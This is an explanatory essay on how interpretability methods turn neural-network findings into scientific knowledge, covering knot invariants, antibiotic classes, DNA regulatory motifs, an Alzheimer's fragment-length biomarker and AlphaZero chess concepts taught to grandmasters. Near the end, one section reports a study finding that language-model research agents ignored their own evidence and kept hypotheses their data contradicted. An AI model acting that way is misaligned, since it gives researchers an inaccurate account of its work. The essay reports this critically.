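The gradients did not show how the numbers fit together. The researchers plotted the signature against the horizontal part of μ, coloured the points by λ, and saw a curved pattern. This led them to define a new quantity, the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle:

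slope = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

Here Re(μ) is the horizontal part of μ and |μ| is its length. The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature, as in two examples from Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*:

| Knot | λ | μ (horizontal, vertical) | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ | 3.93 | 0.72, 1.02 | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28, 0.51 | −18.61 | −16 |

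A linear model that used only the slope also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the mathematicians no longer needed the network.

### Counterexamples and a theorem

The researchers first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is never larger than a constant times the volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this, including one of about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings. But a pattern found in a sample may not hold for other kinds of knots, so they also built about 36,000 knots from braids chosen to break the conjecture, and found counterexamples.

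Davies and colleagues trace the failure to twisting three strands of a knot that run in the same direction. Adding 100 full twists lowers the slope by about 900 but twice the signature by only about 800, so the gap between them grows by about 100. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists one adds. With two or four strands, the slope and twice the signature change by about the same amount. Ordinary samples contain few knots with so many twists in one place, which is why millions of examples had not revealed the problem.

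The revised statement, which they proved, is

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

where c is a constant and r is the injectivity radius, a measure of how narrow the space gets away from the knot. Heavy twisting creates a very short loop in that space, so r shrinks and the theorem allows a larger gap. The injectivity radius had been among the next most important inputs in the saliency analysis. In the examples the researchers computed, c = 0.3 would have been enough. They also proved a version without r, which adds a correction for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times.

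The proof constructs a surface whose edge is the knot, then applies an older theorem that gives the signature from any such surface. It does not use the network. The result implies a lower limit on the complexity of surfaces that the knot bounds in four dimensions, apparently the first information of this kind to come from hyperbolic geometry.

The network's accuracy was enough to show that a relationship existed, and the gradients narrowed the search to three measurements. DeepMind (2021) credits attribution with guiding Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians, to the natural slope. That seems fair, but attribution was probably convenient rather than necessary here. Because the list of inputs was short, retraining the network without each one would probably have identified the same three measurements, and a patient mathematician could have plotted the signature against each input. Mathematicians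 still had to choose the right formula, distrust the first conjecture and find the proof.

Attribution was more useful for a second problem in the study by Davies and colleagues, because nobody could have inspected the inputs by eye. According to a conjecture that had been open for 40 years, certain polynomials, which describe symmetries, depend only on the shape of an associated graph, which can have more than 360,000 nodes. The researchers trained a graph network to predict the polynomials, kept the 1% of nodes with the largest gradients, and counted the types of edge between them. Edges representing a swap with the first or last item in a list were unusually common, although the network's inputs did not include edge labels. This led the researchers to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, and they proved a formula that computes the polynomial from those parts. They also conjectured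 that the formula works for a whole family of such splits, which would settle the original problem if true, and checked this on about three million graphs.

### A class of antibiotics

A chemist can't prove that a molecule will kill bacteria and can test only a small fraction of the candidates. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2023, Felix Wong, Erica Zheng and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained graph neural networks on the results, and used the networks to score another 12,076,365 compounds. According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, other models predicted whether each compound would be toxic to three types of human cell.

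The scores only rank individual molecules. Chemists usually develop a drug by varying one basic structure, so the researchers wanted to know which part of each promising molecule accounted for its score. They used a Monte Carlo tree search, which removes one piece of the molecule after another, has the network score what is left, and mostly explores sequences of removals that keep the score high. It returns the smallest part that still scores well. For example, if a molecule of 30 atoms scores 0.8, a core of 14 atoms scores 0.7, and removing one more ring from the core lowers the score to 0.1, then the core is the explanation.

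Unlike the masks on molecules described earlier, the tree search can handle groups that substitute for each other, because it will find one of them. But the network has to score fragments, which may be unlike the complete molecules in its training data. A fragment that scores highly may also have no effect on a bacterium.

High-scoring molecules that shared such a part formed a putative structural class, and the models identified compounds from five classes. The researchers bought and tested 283 compounds. Two from the same class looked especially promising. They killed MRSA, a drug-resistant form of the bacterium, with very low toxicity to human cells, and each reduced the number of MRSA bacteria about tenfold in mice with either skin or systemic infections.

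Wong and colleagues report that the active compounds were concentrated in the classes the search had suggested. This is the right kind of evidence for an explanation because it compares compounds with and without the highlighted part. The comparison would be most convincing among compounds with equal predicted scores, since higher-scoring compounds should be active more often anyway. A simpler alternative to the tree search is to group high-scoring molecules by ordinary structural similarity, without examining which parts the network used. To test the chemical claim, a chemist can make close relatives of an active compound, with and without the part, and see which ones still kill bacteria.

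The search could not show how the compounds work. Separate experiments indicated that they disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy. The researchers began designing new molecules around similar substructures and shared their findings with Phare Bio, a nonprofit that planned to study the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use. A compound that works in mice is still far from being a usable drug. Published successes also give too favourable a picture of the field because, as Sardar and colleagues note, researchers rarely publish models whose candidates turn out to be inactive.

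### From DNA letters to motifs

Biologists have turned attributions into hypotheses more systematically in work on how DNA controls genes. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short DNA sequences, or motifs, and help switch nearby genes on or off. Finding the motifs that matter is difficult because many sequences match by chance. A given sequence of eight letters would appear about 40,000 times in a random genome as long as a mouse's, and a transcription factor does not attach to most of the places that match its motif.

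BPNet, which Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, is a convolutional network that reads a stretch of DNA and predicts, letter by letter, the results of an experiment that measures where a transcription factor binds. Biologists extract rules from such a network in four steps:

1. Compute how much each DNA letter contributed to the prediction, with DeepLIFT or the related Deep SHAP.
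2. Cut out short stretches with high scores, group similar ones and average each group into a motif. A program called TF-MoDISco does this.
3. Search the genome for places that both resemble the motif and have high contribution scores.
4. Change or insert motifs, alone and in pairs, and see how the predictions respond.

Avsec and colleagues found that in mouse stem cells, the transcription factor Nanog binds preferentially to motifs spaced at multiples of about 10.5 letters. DNA makes one full turn about every 10.5 letters, so these motifs lie on the same side of the helix. They also found that one factor often helps another to bind more than it is helped in return, and they confirmed this by changing single letters of the cells' DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. *MEPP*, a statistical method that looks for motifs at particular distances from one another, later found a similar spacing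 of about 10 letters between the motifs of Nanog and another factor, Sox2. The spacing is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one network, although a second analysis of binding data can't show that the spacing causes the binding.

The attributions also give a better map of working motifs than a plain search for matching sequences. In *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how accessible each stretch of DNA is to proteins. They used the ChromBPNet design of Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025), which separates the biological signal from the preferences of the enzyme used in the experiment. They then checked the motifs mapped from the attributions against binding data not used to train the network. These motifs showed clear signs of binding even when they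 matched the usual sequence poorly. Sites that only the plain search had found showed almost none, even among the 5,000 best matches.

### Identical motifs with different effects

On this map, weak motifs seemed to depend heavily on their neighbours. Weilert and colleagues compared a motif's predicted effect in random DNA with its effect in its natural place. The natural surroundings increased the effect of one motif by about 35% for strong versions and about threefold for weak ones. The best predictor of a weak motif's effect was its distance from the strongest motif nearby.

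The researchers tested this rule at a site in the mouse genome that contains two identical copies of a Sox2 motif, one close to several other motifs and one further away. A search for matching sequences would give both copies the same score, but the network predicted that the first would matter much more. The researchers disabled each copy in turn with CRISPR. Disabling the distant copy made the DNA slightly less accessible, while disabling the closer one reduced accessibility more than threefold and also stopped Sox2 from binding to the distant copy, which was still intact. The sizes of the effects differed somewhat from the predictions.

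This experiment went all the way from an explanation to a fact about cells, and the explanation clearly contributed. The prediction for the unedited DNA was a single accessibility profile, from which the biologists could not have worked out which few letters to change. However, the experiment tested only one pair of motifs at one site. Edits at a second site confirmed that two motifs together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, but the evidence that this happens across the genome still comes from the network.

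### PISA and effects that cancel out

The usual attributions for these networks give each letter a single score for its effect on a whole region. Suppose a motif lowers the signal at one position by 4 and raises it by 2 on either side. The effects add up to 0, so the motif seems to do nothing. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) avoid this with PISA ("pairwise influence by sequence attribution"), which they present in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*. The guide to their software, BPReveal's *PISA*, explains that the method measures how a letter at one position affects the output at another. PISA computes a separate set of Shapley values for each output position and displays them as a grid, with input letters along one side and output positions along the other.

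In fruit fly embryos, the grid revealed a repeated "CA" sequence that makes DNA less accessible at its centre and more accessible on both sides. Ordinary scores did not show it at the site the researchers examined. When they replaced 712 such repeats in the network's input with random letters, the predicted dip disappeared and the total signal hardly changed. This confirms that the network uses the repeats as PISA indicates, but because the mutations were simulated, it doesn't show that the repeats have this effect in a fly.

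PISA was most useful for finding a bias in the data. Cells wrap much of their DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes. Biologists locate nucleosomes with an enzyme, MNase, that digests the unprotected DNA between them, but MNase cuts some sequences more readily than others. A network trained on the remaining fragments learns both the nucleosome positions and the enzyme's sequence bias, so even a perfectly faithful attribution would mix the two.

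McAnany and colleagues separated the nucleosome's effect from the enzyme's by comparing the two ends of each fragment. A DNA letter that affects the nucleosome's position should shift both ends, while one that affects only the enzyme's cutting should matter at the nearer end. If a letter contributes 0.5 to the near end and 0.2 to the far end, about 0.2 of its effect comes from the nucleosome and 0.3 from the enzyme. The researchers added up the enzyme's share at each position, trained a second network to predict it, and used that network to remove the bias from the first. The original network had produced a confusing mixture of motifs, but after the correction all of them were recognisable as motifs that affect nucleosomes. The researchers thus used the explanation to improve the model, and specialists could judge the improvement because they already knew what the right motifs looked like.

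The researchers also used the corrected network to predict what would happen if a strong motif were inserted at one position after another along the yeast genome. The motif's predicted effect on nucleosomes often stopped at particular points. They found 4,498 of these barriers, more than half of them within 100 letters of boundaries in the folding of the genome that another experiment had found. Both kinds of boundary tend to occur near the starts of genes, so some overlap would be expected even if they were unrelated. Many barriers contain no known binding site, only several runs of the letter A, and nobody knows how these runs would block the motif's effect.

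For a laboratory test, the researchers had a program search for up to three mutations that would move a nucleosome off a binding site near the yeast gene *PHO5*. Two of the three mutations it chose created a new motif for Abf1, a protein already known to affect nucleosomes. In yeast with these mutations, the nucleosome moved as predicted. Of two further designs, one worked. Two successes in three designs are encouraging for the network but are weaker evidence for the explanations, because the program searched using the network's predictions alone. The attributions only showed afterwards why the design should work. The edits also did not test the barriers.

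McAnany and colleagues say that PISA finds rules in the sequence but doesn't identify the molecules that carry them out. In fly embryos, for example, the network predicts that a motif for the protein Zelda increases a chemical mark on nearby nucleosomes. Zelda might attract the enzyme that adds the mark, or it might open the DNA so that the enzyme can get in. The network would predict the same mark in both cases, so biologists would have to study the proteins to find out which is true.

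## Learning from a model's internal representations

An attribution scores inputs one at a time, which suits patterns in particular places, such as a motif in DNA. But some properties, such as the length of a DNA fragment or a plan in chess, do not belong to any single letter or square. If a network represents such a property, researchers may be able to find it as a direction in the network's internal activity. They have tried this with a model that detects Alzheimer's disease and with the chess program AlphaZero.

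### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release DNA into the blood. Enzymes cut it mostly between nucleosomes, the protein spools it wraps around, so the lengths of the fragments reflect how the cells had packed it. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* reports that the most common length in blood plasma is about 167 letters. About 147 of them wrap around the spool and about 20 lie beside it. Tumour fragments are generally shorter, so cancer researchers already study fragment length as a way to detect the disease early.

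Pleiades, a network with 7 billion parameters from the company Prima Mente, reads such fragments. It learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token is either a DNA letter or a sign that a letter carries a methyl group, a small chemical tag that helps control which genes are active. To detect Alzheimer's, the company added a classifier that combines the network's representations of a person's fragments, first within selected regions of the genome and then across regions. The classifier's training data came from 81 people in an Oxford study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex.

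Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the AI company then helped Prima Mente find out what the classifier relied on. Linear probes accurately predicted both methylation and fragment length from the network's last layer. Earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the researchers expected methylation to be the main signal. To find out which of the two the classifier used, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

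The researchers also reduced the representations to three dimensions, where the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. The curve's bend seemed to change near 147 and 167 letters. Goodfire suggests that the network represents these lengths more precisely than others. This claim is hard to assess because one passage describes the curve as least bent near 167 letters and another describes a peak there.

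A transformer tracks every token's position, so length might be easy to read even from an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues, who collected reports of plausible explanations of random networks, recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a stated alternative. Here, the alternative could be an untrained Pleiades or a classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses. If either also produced nine features tied to length, Goodfire's result would mean much less. Goodfire reports neither comparison.

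### Eleven measurements and 25 people

The researchers next checked whether fragment length could predict the disease without the network. For each of 354 regions of the genome, they calculated seven measures, such as the median length and the share of fragments shorter than the core of a nucleosome, which gave 2,478 values per person. They then replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions, so that a laboratory procedure that shortened every fragment by five letters, for example, would not change the order of the regions by median length.

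To choose among the measures, they resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 measures that their selection procedure picked at least 90 times. Resampling can't remove a coincidence that is already present in those 81 people. If none of the 2,478 measures were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would still differ between patients and controls at the usual 5% significance level. The important test was therefore on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

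| Measurements in the simple model | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The length model probably does better than guessing, but it could be only slightly better. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, moving one of those patients from the highest score to the lowest would reduce the AUROC by 0.08. The evidence that length works better than methylation is weaker. If the two estimates were independent and both kinds of measurement were equally good, a gap of 0.23 or more would arise by chance about one time in six. Both models scored the same 25 people, so a paired test could be more precise, but Goodfire does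 not report one.

The 0.55 also does not show how well other groups' methylation tests work, because Goodfire made its own methylation measures and put them through the same selection procedure. The test in *Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiles Enable Disease-Specific Detection* instead uses an atlas of six types of human neural cell to work out where the DNA in a blood sample came from.

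### Other reasons for short fragments

Fragment length could also predict the diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the disease. Suppose a clinic left patients' blood standing longer than healthy volunteers' blood. The patients' blood cells would have more time to break down in the tube and release their own DNA, which would change the fragment lengths. Converting the measures to ranks helps only if this affects all regions alike, and testing on a second group doesn't help if its samples had the same problem. In the COVID-19 audit, the same difference in shoulder position appeared in both datasets. Goodfire acknowledges that its analysis can't distinguish real pathology from a confounder.

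When the researchers applied the final classifier to people with Parkinson's disease, it had an AUROC of 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that did not work on data from a new source would also score about 0.5. A fairer test would include Alzheimer's patients from the same source as the Parkinson's patients. Short fragments are also not unique to Alzheimer's, since Heuer (2024) found them in two separate groups of people with ALS, another disease of the nervous system. The pattern across regions of the genome might still differ between diseases.

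The title's claim of a "novel class" of biomarkers also needs some qualification. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* mentions an earlier comparison of blood plasma from Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, in which total DNA was similar but fragmentation patterns differed. Goodfire's more modest statement that nobody had systematically applied fragment analysis to Alzheimer's is easier to defend.

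Training these simple models didn't require a network with 7 billion parameters. A biologist who knew the cancer research could have calculated the same 2,478 measures, compared them with methylation and got the same table. Because of the nine features, a team that had expected methylation looked at length first. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", which seems about right. It can save a lot of laboratory time if the hypotheses it puts first turn out to be true more often than others.

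It is still unknown whether this one is true. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* describes the biomarkers as "currently undergoing experimental validation", with a publication to follow. Neither Goodfire nor Prima Mente appears to have published results from a larger group by early December 2026. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a later conference paper, is about Pleiades itself. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells this kind of analysis. Its article presents Prima Mente as a customer and invites other companies to get in touch.

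Prima Mente is also using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. That study could show whether the full model helps diagnose patients, but showing that fragment length is the reason would take a separate analysis. GEN reports that the model has a success rate of 89% in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein markers such as pTau-217. A neurologist who can already order a protein test would want to know how much fragment length adds to it, but the study of 25 people did not examine this.

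### Features of protein and genome models

Biologists have extracted many more features from models of proteins and genomes, but the evidence for them comes mainly from existing records, not new experiments. For example, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder to extract features from ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. Each amino acid in a protein activates 64 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, and AI agents based on GPT-5 wrote a description of every feature. Eleven categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, cover 16,113 of the features. The descriptions should help biologists search for known properties but are less likely to reveal unknown ones, because a language model asked to describe a strange feature will probably choose the nearest familiar term.

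*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compares the features of a DNA model with known binding sites on human chromosome 14. If a feature is active only at the known sites, it very likely represents them, but biologists have learned nothing new about the chromosome. If it is also active at 50 other places, these might be undiscovered sites or mistakes, and biologists have to test them in cells to find out. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for this sort of search. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that relates such features to biological measurements, more cautiously describes its own tool as "an initial step". None of this work yet has evidence comparable to the CRISPR experiments that confirmed predictions from attributions.

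### Lines of play that AlphaZero prefers

Ideas from a chess program are much easier to test, because a computer can check whether they lead to strong moves and top players can try to learn them. The probes that McGrath and colleagues applied to AlphaZero could find only concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not. One hint that such concepts exist came from Go, when the program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with its 37th move in the second game of their match.

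AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions, with a search that explores possible continuations. The search leaves a record of the line of play it prefers and the lines it rejects. If the preferred line follows some plan, there may be a direction in the network's activity that is more active along this line than along the others. Schut and colleagues look for the vector v that solves

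minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations in one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the corresponding list for a rejected line. As with the probes, minimising the sum of the absolute values leaves only a few units in the concept. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so the program must also require a minimum margin.

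For instance, a layer might have two units and a required margin of 1. The preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are 2 and −1 at the first step, and 1 and 0.5 at the second. The vector (0.8, 0.4) gives margins of 1.2 and 1, and its entries add up to 1.2. The vector (1, 0) gives margins of 2 and 1, and its entries add up to only 1. The program therefore chooses (1, 0), and the concept depends on the first unit alone.

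Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, and most of them are meaningless. The researchers narrow the choice by comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones, which branch off after different numbers of moves. They ignore pairs that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

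The researchers applied the method to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on chess's Elo rating scale, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other. What it had learned between the two versions was likely to be difficult. To decide which layers to search, the researchers estimated how many independent directions were occupied by positions from AlphaZero's games and by positions from human grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the estimates were 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for the grandmasters, although those for the raw input were almost equal (728 and 730).

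Schut and colleagues take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. But AlphaZero learned from its own games, so the difference may only mean that its network represents in more detail the kinds of position that occur in those games.

### Filters for teachable and new concepts

A vector may fit one position and be useless in others, so for each concept the researchers searched for prototypes, other positions where the same vector also scores the preferred line above a rejected one at every step. They then tested whether a weaker player could learn from these prototypes. The weaker player was the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

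The remaining concepts could be taught efficiently. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level on the concept that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 further training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, which had no special connection with the concept. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from studying instructive positions, whatever concept they illustrate.

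For novelty, the researchers asked whether a concept is easier to build out of directions from AlphaZero's games or from human ones:

novelty = |v − best reconstruction from human games|² − |v − best reconstruction from AlphaZero's games|²

If v is (1, 2) and the human games supply only the direction (1, 0), the closest reconstruction is (1, 0), with a squared error of 4. If AlphaZero's games supply only (0, 1), the closest is (0, 2), with a squared error of 1. The novelty score is the difference, 3. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original concepts passed both filters.

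The score compares AlphaZero only with the games people have played, which don't reflect everything they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. Expert opinion is therefore a useful second check on novelty.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

Four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles took part in the final test. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

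| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this average and this split can't have a standard error below about 0.3. The improvement is still larger than chance would usually produce, but by much less than the reported error implies.

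In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, by the usual count nine points of material for six. The sacrifice works because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. White would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square. In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero sacrificed a pawn next to its own king to open up the position. The grandmaster found neither idea and called the second "not natural". This player's score on the concept rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

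Schut and colleagues can't say exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats for long-term goals, and they linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces by comparing its vector with those of known chess concepts. The grandmasters could have learned this concept or a more general lesson, that the obvious move is usually wrong in this test. Any strong player might realise this after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions and look for a stranger move, an effect psychologists call priming. The researchers acknowledge the possibility but argue that players at this level search for unusual moves anyway.

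That argument is not very convincing, because the grandmasters had missed 39 of the first 52 moves, so a general hint could have helped them whatever their habits. A control group would have answered the question. Half of the players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on other concepts before everyone took the same final test. If both groups improved equally, the particular concepts would not have mattered. The researchers had made this kind of comparison for the artificial students, but with only four champions and little of their time, they chose to try more concepts instead. They describe the result as a proof of concept. It is good evidence that strong players can learn from AlphaZero's choices, but weaker evidence that they learned the 13 concepts.

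The test also measured agreement with AlphaZero's move rather than success in games. A plan that requires twenty precise moves may be best for AlphaZero but a poor choice for a human who can't calculate them.

### Results that experts cannot understand

Unlike chess players, who can use a plan without explaining it, scientists usually need to explain what they use, and some fear that they soon won't be able to. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins about this problem. Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon find solutions that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from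 first principles.

The alternative view is that a reliable result is valuable whether or not anyone understands it. London makes this kind of argument in defence of medical treatments with unknown mechanisms. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, asks separately whether people can know something on the basis of an AI's output and how AI can help them understand the world. A doctor with an accurate test may be content with the knowledge, but a researcher who wants to develop a drug would also need to understand why short DNA fragments are associated with the disease, if they are.

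Mathematicians now have an example of a reliable result that arrived before they understood it. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents had explored different approaches in parallel, and the proof checker Lean verified the result. Schneider (2026) points out in *Headlines and inside stories* that mathematicians were still working through the proof more than two weeks later.

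Krenn thinks that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break incomprehensible solutions into manageable pieces. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that small pieces are not enough, because Lean already divides a proof into steps so simple that a computer can check each one. People need larger pieces, each with a purpose they can recognise, like the natural slope in the work on knots.

Been Kim, who took part in the AlphaZero study, now works on teaching people at least some of what networks have learned. Kim borrows from educational psychology the idea of a "zone of proximal development", the range of things learners can't do alone but can do with help. The study therefore used champions, the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas. Their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind its moves, although Newsroom America notes that it is hard to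 tell how much.

The method may not transfer easily to science. A chess puzzle has a position, a best move and a program that can evaluate any other move in seconds. A disease has no obvious equivalent, and checking one answer may take years. Scientists also have to convince colleagues, and a biologist who could reliably pick out the right DNA fragments but couldn't explain how would struggle to publish. Kim accepts that researchers may learn nothing from some complex networks but thinks it urgent to try, partly so that today's children can still become experts and have the satisfaction of deep understanding.

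### Readable models written by AI

Scientists can ask an AI to write a model in a form they can already read, such as an equation or a short program, instead of training a network and then trying to understand it. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl set out a three-part programme to constrain, build and interpret such models. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) combines choosing a model with estimating its parameters, and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) applies the idea to how people and machines reason.

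A readable model can still be wrong. Suppose a biologist counts 100, 190 and 344 cells on three successive days. An AI might propose that the number multiplies by 1.86 every day, which gives 186 and 346 for the second and third days. It might also propose

cells tomorrow = cells today + cells today × (1 − cells today / 1,000)

which gives 190 and 344. Both formulas fit the counts to within about 2%. According to the first, the population grows forever. According to the second, it levels off at 1,000 because the cells run out of room. Three counts can't settle which is right, but the biologist can see how the formulas differ and which measurement would separate them. On the fourth day, the first predicts about 643 cells and the second about 570. With two neural networks that fitted equally well, the biologist would first have had to work out what each had assumed about growth.

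This advantage depends on the AI, or the person using it, actually making the fourth measurement and accepting the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that research agents based on language models often don't. They routinely ignored evidence they had collected, committed to hypotheses without testing them, and did not revise them when the data contradicted them. The study contrasts them with DENDRAL, one of the first AI programs to produce a scientific result, which showed its reasoning at every step. Such an agent might give the biologist a clear formula that its own data had ruled out.

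*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that such systems should publish an ordinary paper, including relevant failed experiments, linked to a structured file of claims, data, analyses and uncertainties that a computer can check. With both, the biologist could find out whether the agent had considered the formula that levels off, and whether it had counted the cells on the fourth day before rejecting that formula.
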